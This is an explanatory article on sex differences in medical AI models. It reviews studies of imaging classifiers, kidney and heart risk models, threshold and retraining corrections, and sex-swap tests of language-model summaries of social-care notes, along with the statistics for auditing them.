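X-ray models have to learn everything from the image. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a much simpler model would be less sensitive to the mix of men and women in its training data. The study compared two models that detect Alzheimer's disease using MRI scans. One was a convolutional neural network that received the whole three-dimensional scan. The other was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and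 converts the sum to a probability. Its four inputs were the patient's age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two brain regions involved in memory.

Each combined training and validation set had 379 people, 34.1% of them with Alzheimer's, and the share of women again went from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The sets were nested, so the women in the 50% set were also in the 75% set. This reduces the chance that two models differ only because different women happened to be drawn. Petersen and colleagues tested the models on five groups of 100 people, evenly divided by sex and diagnosis. They also tested them on a harder task, predicting which of 514 people with mild cognitive impairment would receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis within five years. Then they fitted a line to the results and checked whether its slope differed significantly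 from zero.

The share of women in the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression. The model had few weights, and the researchers had chosen its inputs in advance, so it had little room to adapt to one sex. It also outperformed the neural network. Its AUROC was still significantly higher for women than for men, so a model can have a sex gap even when the training mix has no significant effect on it.

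The neural network tended to improve for both sexes as the share of women rose. The trend was significant in three comparisons, all in the group with mild impairment: AUROC for men, accuracy for men and accuracy for women. Under-representation cannot explain why men did better when the training data contained fewer men. Petersen and colleagues hypothesize that women's scans may be more useful as training examples, because the disease may progress differently in women and doctors may diagnose them at an earlier stage. Age could also have contributed. Among the participants with Alzheimer's or worsening impairment, women were on average almost four years younger than men, so replacing men with women probably made the sick patients in the training data younger.

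The experiment may understate the effect of the training mix. The software that prepared the scans used reference maps of the brain from earlier studies, so even the models trained only on men contained some information about women. Petersen and colleagues also noticed that the mix seemed to affect accuracy more than AUROC. They set each model's decision threshold using patients with the same sex mix as the training data, so an unbalanced sample could distort the threshold as well as the ranking. Reporting only AUROC would hide any distortion of the threshold.

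Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for skin cancer in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, using smartphone photographs of 1,179 skin lesions from patients in Brazil. They trained a logistic regression on ten features, such as the lesion's asymmetry and color, and a neural network on the photographs. They kept each patient's lesions together in either the training set or the test set, because a model may do well on a patient it has already seen without having learned much about cancer.

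Pedersen and colleagues call both models robust, meaning only that they found no statistically significant change in either model's results as the share of women varied. The neural network's accuracy for women did rise with the share of women (p = 0.04), but because they ran eight such tests, they used a cut-off of about 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05. With a dataset this small, the tests could easily miss a real effect of moderate size.

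Across all the training mixes, the neural network did better for men:

| Model | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | AUROC for women | AUROC for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 68.2% | 68.4% | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| Neural network | 65.0% | 68.7% | 0.716 | 0.758 |

Only the neural network's differences were statistically significant, but they are less reliable than the p-values of 0.0006 and 0.007 suggest. To save computing time, Pedersen and colleagues tested their 50 neural networks on only two groups of 104 patients, compared with five test groups for the logistic regression. The neural network results for women therefore come from at most 104 women. If those women happened to have lesions that were harder to classify, all 50 networks would show the same gap.

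Earlier studies on skin cancer also disagree. Pedersen and colleagues cite a model with an AUROC of 0.77 for women and 0.91 for men, as well as two studies that found no significant difference. One of those two studies trained a model on balanced data, and the other tested a network already approved for sale. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that image quality may explain part of the disagreement, because the study of the approved network used images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows lesions more clearly than a phone does.

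### The kidney model trained on veterans

Researchers created the imbalance in these experiments, but the data for a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, was severely imbalanced from the start. Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published the model in 2019. It used the records of more than 700,000 veterans to predict the condition up to 48 hours in advance. Women made up 6.38% of the patients, and the developers acknowledged that the model did worse for them, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*.

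Women were a small share of this dataset, but it was so large that they still numbered about 45,000, more than all the patients in the NIH X-ray collection. For rare outcomes, though, the number of women who become ill matters more than the total number of women.

Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether the shortage of women caused the gap. They rebuilt a version of the model from 278,813 VA hospitalizations (University of Michigan, *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works, but not without some tweaking*). Their version combined 160 decision trees, each of which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. They tested it on veterans and at Michigan's hospital, where about half the patients were women. Then they added ten trees trained on Michigan patients and tested the updated model on both groups. The table shows AUROC for predicting severe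 kidney injury.

| Patients tested | Model | AUROC for women | AUROC for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Original | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan | Updated | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Veterans | Original | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| Veterans | Updated | 0.691 | 0.828 |

At Michigan, the update cut the gap from about 6 points to 3, but among veterans it rose from about 13 points to 14. Cao's team concluded that the shortage of women in the original training data could not fully explain the gap, because if it did, data from a hospital with similar numbers of women and men should have helped women veterans too.

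Cao's team next checked whether women veterans were simply a different type of patient. They selected a group of Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model performed about as well on this group as on Michigan patients in general. The team therefore thinks that the VA may treat women and men differently in ways that affect the predictions. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not measure how the VA treats its patients. The two groups of women could also have differed in characteristics that the team did not match.

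The evidence that the update widened the gap for veterans is weak, because only 94 women in the entire VA sample developed severe kidney injury and the test used a fifth of that sample. The 95% confidence interval for women's AUROC ran from 0.65 to 0.77 before the update and from 0.63 to 0.75 after it, so the two-point drop could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the update did not noticeably help women veterans.

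The improvement at Michigan is also hard to attribute to the added women, because the update changed the hospital and the sex mix at the same time. For moderate or severe injury, AUROC at Michigan rose from 0.65 to 0.81 for women and from 0.66 to 0.82 for men. The similar gains suggest that the new trees mostly adapted the model to Michigan's patients and records. Models often improve when developers adjust them to a new hospital. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, describes another kidney model that improved this way at five hospitals in China. To separate the two effects, Cao's team could have updated the model once with Michigan women and once with the same number of Michigan men. If both updates had helped women equally, the benefit would have come from using local data rather than from adding women.

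### When more data from women should help

Adding data from women is most likely to help when women are a small minority in the training data and the model learns its own features from images. The X-ray experiments support this when women make up 25% or less of the data, but they give little reason to expect much improvement from raising women's share from 43.5% to 50%.

The effect of unbalanced training data on simpler models is less clear. Women are 24% of the patients in the Indian liver dataset, a share that would be worrying for an X-ray network. But a logistic regression that uses a few blood tests is more like the Alzheimer's model that was unaffected by the sex ratio of its training data. The ratio can still matter if a disease changes a blood test in opposite directions in women and men. A model with a single weight for that test will then fit one sex badly, and the share of each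 sex in the training data will help determine which.

Enough of the added women also need to have the disease. Ten thousand more women veterans with healthy kidneys would do little to improve a model trained on fewer than a hundred women with severe kidney injury. Ideally, the added women also come from the place where doctors will use the model, since the Michigan data did not noticeably improve predictions for women at the VA.

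More data will not correct a fault that the new records share with the old ones, such as missed diagnoses. It also won't help much when the gap comes from the patients in the test set, as seems to be true for pneumothorax in the NIH images. There, the developer would do better to stop the model from relying on chest drains.

A developer can use existing data to estimate the value of new data before paying for it. The developer keeps all the men in the training set and trains the model with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the women, repeating each step with several random draws. Unlike the standard experiment, this one adds women without removing men. If sensitivity and AUROC for women are still rising at the last step, more women will probably help. If they leveled off at half, the money would be better spent on having specialists check the labels of women the model misclassifies.

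## Comparing a medical classifier's errors for women and men

Before collecting more data from women or retraining a model, a developer should find out whether a sex gap comes from the decision threshold or from the model being worse at ranking women with the disease above women without it. An audit does this by running the model on patients with known diagnoses and comparing the results for women and men. In the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, the gap came mostly from the threshold, but a 2026 pneumonia model ranked women less accurately than men.

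### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model's scores for men follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for men without the disease and 2 for men with it. Women's scores have the same spread but average 0.5 lower in both groups, at −0.5 and 1.5.

The difference between the scores of a random sick man and a random healthy man has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The men's AUROC is therefore Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average scores of sick and healthy women are also 2 apart, so the women's AUROC is the same.

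Suppose a hospital flags everyone who scores 1.16 or more. This threshold is 0.84 below the average for sick men but only 0.34 below the average for sick women, so the model misses a larger share of sick women than of sick men.

| Group | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.16 | 80% | 12% |
| Women | 1.16 | 63% | 5% |
| Women | 0.66 | 80% | 12% |

A threshold of 0.66 for women removes both gaps, but more healthy women get a false alarm.

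At the shared threshold, the classifier misses more cases in women but raises fewer false alarms. This suggests that women's scores are lower overall. If it made more of both errors for women, it would be worse at distinguishing women who have the condition from those who don't.

### How to run the audit

The audit by Lotfinia and colleagues is a useful template. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, built by pairing each of nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) with a simple classifier for each of 13 findings.

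The tester should choose the measures and the threshold before seeing any results. An audit needs AUROC as well as sensitivity and the false positive rate. The threshold should be one a hospital would use, because the gap between women and men depends on it. At a threshold so low that the model flags almost everyone, sensitivity is close to 100% for both sexes and the gap nearly disappears. Lotfinia and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of cases in a separate group of patients, then applied it to everyone in the test.

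**Women and men are best compared within the same hospital.** If one hospital treats more men and takes more of its X-rays at the bedside, where image quality is worse, pooling its patients with another hospital's could make the difference in image quality look like a sex gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their chest X-ray patients, 28 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between women and men, but none did when they measured the gap within each hospital and averaged the results.

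Age and the direction of the X-ray beam can also differ between women and men. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among patients of similar age, among X-rays taken from the same direction, and with both restrictions at once. The gap in false positive rates remained significant in at least 101 of the 117 models each time, so these two factors do not explain most of it.

To test whether a gap between women and men could be due to chance, the tester draws patients, rather than individual X-rays, at random from the test set until the sample is as large as the original. The same patient can be drawn more than once, and each draw includes all of that patient's X-rays. The tester then recalculates each sex's result and repeats the process, in this case 1,000 times. Subtracting each sex's original result from its resampled results leaves only the variation due to chance. If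 that variation rarely produces a gap as large as the observed one, the observed gap is statistically significant.

Resampling images instead of patients would exaggerate the amount of evidence. The test set from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, has about four X-rays per patient, and the NIH test set has about nine. If a model mistakes a woman's old scar for disease, it may do so on all nine of her X-rays, and resampling images would treat those as nine independent errors.

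Lotfinia and colleagues measured how much this matters by randomly shuffling patients' recorded race. Any difference between the shuffled groups was due to chance, so a sound test at the usual 0.05 cut-off should have given a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Measure | False alarms when resampling patients | False alarms when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
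| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

They ran this check on race groups, so the figures may differ for women and men. But the cause, several similar images from one patient, is the same. An audit that counts images can easily show a sex gap in false positive rates where none exists.

**Multiple tests need a correction.** With a cut-off of 0.05, a tester who checks 117 models with no real gap should expect about six significant results by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false discoveries to 5% of the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off that rises with its rank. With five tests, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.019, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the first three count as significant. A stricter method that used 0.01 for all five would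 keep only the first.

Reporting the **smallest gap the test could detect** shows readers how large a gap a non-significant result could hide. For the average within-hospital AUROC gap between women and men, the median smallest detectable gap was 0.035 before correction for multiple tests, so a smaller gap would usually have gone unnoticed.

If the model catches about 80% of cases and the test includes *n* sick patients of each sex, each counted once, the gap in sensitivity between women and men must exceed roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*) to be significant at the 0.05 level.

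| Sick patients of each sex | Smallest significant gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points |
| 250 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a test will miss a true gap of exactly this size about half the time. Lotfinia and colleagues showed how weak such tests can be by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled race group. Their test detected the resulting gap 25% of the time when the typical AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078.

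### Chest X-ray models in five datasets

The results for sex vary by dataset:

| Dataset | Models tested | Significant AUROC gap | Significant gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| NIH | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In PadChest, seven models detected an enlarged heart better in women than in men, with AUROCs 0.023 to 0.036 higher. The eighth model detected consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

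The counts for false positive rates include gaps in either direction, so they do not measure how often women fared worse. The sex with the lower false positive rate was also not necessarily served better, because it often had lower sensitivity too. This happened in 102 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, compared with about 59 expected by chance, and in 87 models in CheXpert. Most of these models therefore behaved like the invented one above, giving one sex lower scores overall. However, the 93 significant results are not independent, because the models share patients and encoders.

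These results are consistent with the drop in AUROC that Larrazabal and colleagues found when one sex supplied a quarter or less of the training images. About 44% of the images in these test sets came from women, and most of the training images came from the same hospitals. A mild imbalance could still have lowered women's AUROC by a point or two without being detected in this audit.

### Sick patients whom a model calls healthy

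Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion about some of the same data in an earlier study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, and compared underdiagnosis rates, the share of sick patients whom a model labels "no finding".

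The rate was higher for women in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the combined data, but higher for men in the NIH data. The combined data adds little independent evidence because it includes the patients from the other three collections, which leaves two hospitals where women fared worse and one where men did. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying, so its patients may be less typical.

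In each case, the sex with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were selectively calling some groups healthy, because random errors would have raised both rates. That is a fair description of the outcome, but they used one threshold for everyone, chosen to balance missed cases against incorrect flags, so a shift in one sex's scores would produce the same pattern. Their main results also give AUROC only for all patients together. The study is therefore good evidence that error rates were unequal, but weak evidence that the models were worse at ranking sick women above healthy ones.

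The differences are probably too large to be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined the published underdiagnosis rates for MIMIC-CXR patients grouped by race and sex. The highest and lowest rates were 12.2 percentage points apart, compared with about 3.6 points expected by chance after allowing for repeated X-rays. Because these groups combine race and sex, the gap between women and men alone could be much smaller.

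Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker dispute the interpretation in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022). They argue that we should expect a single threshold to give unequal error rates when groups differ in age or in how common disease is. In CheXpert, the share of X-rays with no finding is 7% to 9% among women over 40, depending on race, and 14% to 21% among women under 40. A model that recognizes youth from an X-ray may therefore give all young patients higher "no finding" scores, including those who are ill. A developer can correct a gap that arises this way by adjusting the thresholds or reweighting the training data, but has to relabel the images if the gap comes from missed diagnoses in the labels.

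The figures from Bernhardt and colleagues are more persuasive about age than about sex, because they do not compare women with men. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease rates differ, since a patient whose disease is missed loses care either way. The two positions are compatible, because the gap harms patients whatever its cause, though the right correction depends on that cause.

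Confidence intervals should be checked as carefully as the gaps themselves. Yang and colleagues tested a vision-language model, which learns from X-rays and their written reports, on 48 findings in PadChest. The gap in missed findings between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Yet only 102 cases had this finding. If half of them were women, the usual margin of error on the gap would be close to 20 points in either direction, so the published interval cannot reflect the uncertainty from having so few patients. The largest of 48 gaps also tends to be an overestimate.

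### Heart and liver models with few women

Sex gaps in models that predict heart disease have received little attention. Straw and colleagues read 60 papers on such models in full and found only three that reported sex differences in performance. They then rebuilt published models using two public datasets.

The first dataset contains the records of 299 people with heart failure, 105 of them women, and the models predict which patients died. Straw and colleagues built 16 versions of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), using four mixes of women and men and four sets of inputs. For each version, they split the data into training and test sets 100 times and averaged the results. In 13 versions, the model missed a significantly larger share of deaths among women than among men, by 3 to 18 percentage points. Two versions showed no significant difference, and one, trained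 only on women, missed slightly more deaths among men.

The direction is fairly consistent, but the evidence is much weaker than "13 of 16" makes it seem. Only 34 women in the dataset died, and all 16 versions rely on those deaths. The significance tests also treat the 100 runs as if each had new patients, which is the same mistake as treating several X-rays of one patient as if they came from different patients.

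The version trained on the original mix with all the inputs missed about 36% of deaths among women and 28% among men. Treating the 100 runs as independent gives this 7.5-point gap a standard error of about 2 points, so it appears highly significant. Counting each death once, with 34 among women and 62 among men, gives a standard error of about 10 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The largest gap, 18 points, is about twice its standard error, which would be borderline for a single test but is unconvincing for the largest of 16. The version that produced it missed 85% of deaths among women and 67% among men, so it would be little use for either sex.

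All these models used a threshold of 0.5, a common software default that Straw and colleagues kept because the published models had used it. But only about a third of the patients died, and a lower threshold would have correctly flagged more of those deaths in both sexes. A hospital would be unlikely to choose 0.5 if it considered missing a death worse than a false alarm.

The second dataset concerns coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. The model trained on the original data missed 25% of cases in women and 13% in men. Straw and colleagues then balanced the sexes by adding synthetic female patients, which a program created by blending real women's records. The miss rate fell to 5% for women but barely changed for men, at 12%, so the gap reversed. On the heart failure data, the same method made the model less accurate and did not remove the gap. Straw and colleagues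 point out that synthetic patients add no new information to the dataset. Anyone repeating this experiment should set aside the test patients before creating synthetic ones. Otherwise, the test may include synthetic women who closely resemble real women in the training data.

Another method penalizes a model during training when its error rates differ by sex. On the heart failure data, it cut the gap in missed cases only from 21 to 20 percentage points. On the coronary data, it cut the gap from 28 to 19 points, but overall accuracy fell from 86% to 83%.

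Balancing had mixed results for the liver models too. Adding synthetic records of women raised the overall accuracy of all four model types. But when the researchers also reduced the inputs to the five most useful, the rate of missed disease was still 10 to 23 percentage points higher for women than for men, even though accuracy was 5 to 7 points higher for women.

### A pneumonia model that ranked women less well

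In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using a public set of 26,684 X-rays. They tested it on 1,000 images, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other images for each sex. AUROC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women.

At the shared threshold, the model found slightly fewer cases in women and gave them more false alarms. In the invented example, by contrast, women had more of one error and fewer of the other. Raising the threshold for women would have reduced their false alarms, but the model would have missed even more of their pneumonia cases.

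Haupt and colleagues tried to correct the model with two changes to its training. They included equal numbers of women and men, with and without pneumonia, in every batch of training images. They also used adversarial debiasing, in which a second classifier is trained to identify the patient's sex from the main model's internal representation of the image, and the main model is trained to make this harder.

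| | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia cases found (of 250) | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |

The correction narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 7.3 to 2.5 points but widened the gap in sensitivity from 2.0 to 5.6 points. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. But after the correction, the model found one more case among women and gave them four fewer false alarms. The sensitivity gap widened because the model found ten more cases among men, who also had eight more false alarms. A tester who looked only at the gaps might wrongly think the correction had made detection worse for women.

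The evidence for both the gap and the fix is limited. The 95% confidence interval for the original AUROC gap runs from 0.002 to 0.091, so it only just excludes zero. Haupt and colleagues compared the sexes on six measures without adjusting for multiple tests. Their images are a subset of the NIH collection, where Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex gap in AUROC. The two studies used different models, labels and test patients, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but together they make a large and general gap less likely.

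It's also unclear which change to the training helped. The AUROC gap was 0.027 with balanced batches alone and 0.003 with adversarial debiasing alone. Haupt and colleagues credit the debiasing with most of the improvement, but the intervals for the two versions overlap almost entirely, and both include the original gap of 0.045.

To look for a cause, Haupt and colleagues used heat maps that estimate which parts of an image influenced the model. On average, 65% of the highlighted area's weight fell inside the lungs for men and 61% for women. The share was lowest, at 42%, in women who received false alarms. The model may therefore have relied more on features outside the lungs in women, such as soft tissue or the edges of the image. But such heat maps are imprecise, and the team did not test the explanation by masking those areas.

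### Separate thresholds or retraining

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues compared the two corrections. They used a US health survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack. The model had to identify these people from their other answers. With a single threshold for both sexes, chosen to catch 85% of all cases, it found 75.4% of the cases among women and 89.0% of those among men.

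The researchers then tried several corrections. One set a separate threshold for each sex. Another retrained the model with extra weight on combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rarer than expected, such as women who had had a heart attack. A third deleted the parts of the model that used the person's sex. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. The last column is the gap in positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition.

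| Correction | Overall false positive rate | Gap in sensitivity | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 12.8 points | 14.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Separate thresholds | 33.7% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Retraining with new weights | 33.8% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Deleting sex from the model | 35.2% | 4.3 points | 6.4 points | 8.3 points |

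Separate thresholds worked about as well as retraining and are much easier to apply. Deleting sex from the model was less effective and caused more false alarms, because other survey answers still correlated with sex.

The corrections that equalized the error rates also widened the gap in positive predictive value. This follows from a difference in how common the disease is. Return to the invented scores, and suppose that 100 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women have the disease:

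| Group | Threshold | Cases found | False alarms | Flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.16 | 80 of 100 | 111 of 900 | 42% |
| Women | 1.16 | 32 of 50 | 46 of 950 | 41% |
| Women | 0.66 | 40 of 50 | 117 of 950 | 25% |

With the shared threshold, a flagged woman is almost as likely to be ill as a flagged man. With separate thresholds, the model finds the same share of cases in both sexes, but only a quarter of the flagged women are ill. When a disease is more common in one sex, no imperfect classifier can have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value for both sexes, so the hospital has to decide which of the three matters most.

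In this example, the lower threshold finds eight more sick women but also produces 71 more false alarms. That tradeoff is good if the disease is dangerous and the next step is a cheap blood test, but it may be poor if the next step is an invasive procedure. Haupt and colleagues similarly point out that, for pneumonia, missed cases matter more when a model is used to decide who gets seen first, while false alarms matter more when they lead to unnecessary antibiotics or hospital stays.

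Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group, and that small groups give unreliable thresholds. The number of thresholds also grows quickly, because combining two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups would require 32. These objections are weaker for sex alone, which needs only two thresholds and usually has large groups. But the hospital still needs data from enough women with the disease to set the women's threshold. With 100 such women, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 80% is about 8 percentage points in either direction.

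A more serious objection, for models like the pneumonia one, is that separate thresholds can equalize both error rates only if the model can reach the same combination of sensitivity and false positive rate for women and men. If it performs worse for women at every useful threshold, the only way to equalize both rates is to make the results worse for men, for example by changing some of their results at random, which would help no one. The developer would do better to look for what makes the women's cases harder, such as poor labels or missing inputs, and then retrain the model.

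A threshold that works at one hospital may also fail at another. Lotfinia and colleagues used the same models and thresholds on each dataset, but most models had a significant gap in false positive rates in the Boston data (MIMIC-CXR) and none did in the NIH data. The NIH test had only a quarter as many patients, so it may have missed some gaps. Still, a lower threshold for women that corrected a gap in Boston could create one elsewhere. Thresholds seem more stable over time. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their shared thresholds to the next year's survey, their ten models still caught about 86% of cases, although this figure does not show whether separate thresholds for women and men would have worked as well.

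Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold before retraining, although they did not test any correction. That order makes sense when AUROC is similar for both sexes. The hospital can set the women's threshold using data from some of its own patients, then check both error rates on other patients. If AUROC is clearly lower for women, retraining is worth the effort, but it can shift the scores of both sexes, so the hospital will then need to reset the thresholds.

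## Swapping the patient's sex in care notes and patient messages

A summary of someone's care notes has no single right answer, so a tester can't audit its error rate, but they can swap the person's sex in the notes and check whether the summary changes. In a test on care records from London, one language model from 2024 mentioned health problems more often in summaries about men than in summaries of the same notes about women. Another model showed no significant difference. A separate study found that models wrongly advised women more often than men to manage their symptoms at home, but that comparison did not use swapped pairs, so it is harder to interpret.

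### Counterfactual fairness

The idea behind the test is counterfactual fairness. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, takes the definition from a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues. A model is fair to a person if its output would be the same had the person's sex been different and everything else stayed the same. As a formula:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every output y and every alternative a′

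A is the person's recorded sex, with value a, and X is everything else known about them. Ŷ(a) is the model's output with the sex left as it is, and Ŷ(a′) is its output with the sex changed to a′.

The formula compares probabilities, not single outputs. This matters because a language model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose a model advises a patient to stay at home in 30% of runs, whether the message describes a woman or a man. This model meets the definition exactly. But if the tester runs each version once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and the tester may mistake the difference for an effect of sex.

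### How to run a swap test

1. Choose real texts of the kind the system will handle.
2. Remove any text whose meaning depends on the person's sex. Rickman excluded notes that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, for example. The test then says nothing about how the model handles such cases.
3. Swap the pronouns, titles, names and words such as "lady". A new name should not suggest a different ethnic background, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency triage, drew replacements from lists matched by race.
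4. Check that nothing else changed. Software can compare the number of sentences and words, but it will miss a one-for-one replacement such as "weak" for "frail", so someone should also read a sample.
5. Generate several outputs for each version, using the same settings.
6. Score the outputs with a measure that gives the same result for a woman and a man when the text is otherwise identical.
7. Test the differences for significance and correct for the number of tests, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

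The fourth step is easy to get wrong. For a study of patient messages, a language model rewrote a Reddit post in which a woman described a seizure. It changed the woman to a man, as intended, but it also changed her boyfriend to a girlfriend and the nurse who dismissed her symptoms from "she" to "he". If the advice had changed, the tester could not have been sure that the patient's sex was the reason.

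Even a swap that changes only the patient's sex can mislead, because models also change their answers after edits unrelated to sex. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 exam-style medical cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant.

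A tester can allow for this by adding a paraphrase that keeps the person's sex and changes about as many words as the swap does. If the swap changes the output no more than the paraphrase does, the result is not good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to sex.

The direction of the changes also helps separate the effect of sex from that of rewording. Rewording should not consistently favor either sex, but a real effect of sex should move the output one way when a woman is changed to a man and the other way when a man is changed to a woman. Yang, Levy and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the stricter comparison can still detect bias.

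### Care records from London

When social workers in England assess someone for care, they write a short portrait of the person's needs. Rickman found 2,030 portraits of at least 200 words in the records of 3,046 older people in one London local authority, and paired portraits with versions in which the person's sex was swapped. After removing duplicates, unsuitable texts, texts longer than 500 words and pairs that differed in more than the person's sex, Rickman had 617 pairs. The original was about a woman in 361 of them and about a man in 256.

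Four models summarized both versions of every note. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 date from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART date from 2019. Each model wrote six summaries of each version, with different length limits, for a total of 29,616 (617 notes × 2 versions × 4 models × 6 summaries). LSE's announcement of the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives this figure as the number of pairs, but there were 14,808 pairs.

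Rickman first used two programs to score sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording was. Both rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. One of them, SiEBERT, labels each sentence as positive or negative and scored the summaries of women 0.042 higher, or about four more positive sentences in every hundred. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference on either program. T5's were slightly more negative about women, and the direction for BART depended on the program.

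Because Gemma's sentiment scores alone might suggest a bias against men, Rickman also counted words related to four themes. The original notes used these words equally often for both sexes, so any difference came from the summaries.

| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
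| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgments | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's summaries of men had 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, as did the difference in words about appearance. The extra health words probably explain the negative sentiment, and they could benefit men because councils allocate care according to need.

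Rickman then compared individual words. To count as different, a word had to pass two significance tests, one of them corrected for the number of words. Gemma had 34 such words, BART 21, T5 two and Llama 3 none. These are some of Gemma's:

| Word | Summaries of women | Summaries of men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
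| disabled | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of Gemma's summaries, an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, the summary described her as "independent" despite her limitations and able to manage her own personal care. In another pair, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications".

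Such pairs show what the difference looks like, but not how common it is. Rickman chose them as illustrations, and because the model's output is random, two summaries of the same note can differ by chance. The word counts are better evidence, and they are less one-sided than the examples, since both "unable" and "able" were more common for men.

The largest difference is in the use of the word "text". Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing him. Five of the six settings limited the summary's length, so these openings may have left less room for women's health problems. Comparing only the summaries without a limit would test this.

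Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men or omitted real ones for women. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which a summary named a condition that was not in the notes, 11 of them in summaries of women. Gemma's summaries of men and women therefore differed mainly because they omitted more about women.

The paraphrase problem is less serious here than in a count of changed answers, because sensitivity to wording alone should not make Gemma's summaries consistently include more about men's health. However, the study does not show that women would receive less care. Rickman argues that biased summaries could influence care managers, but did not test this. An in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary, though Rickman doubts it would do so completely.

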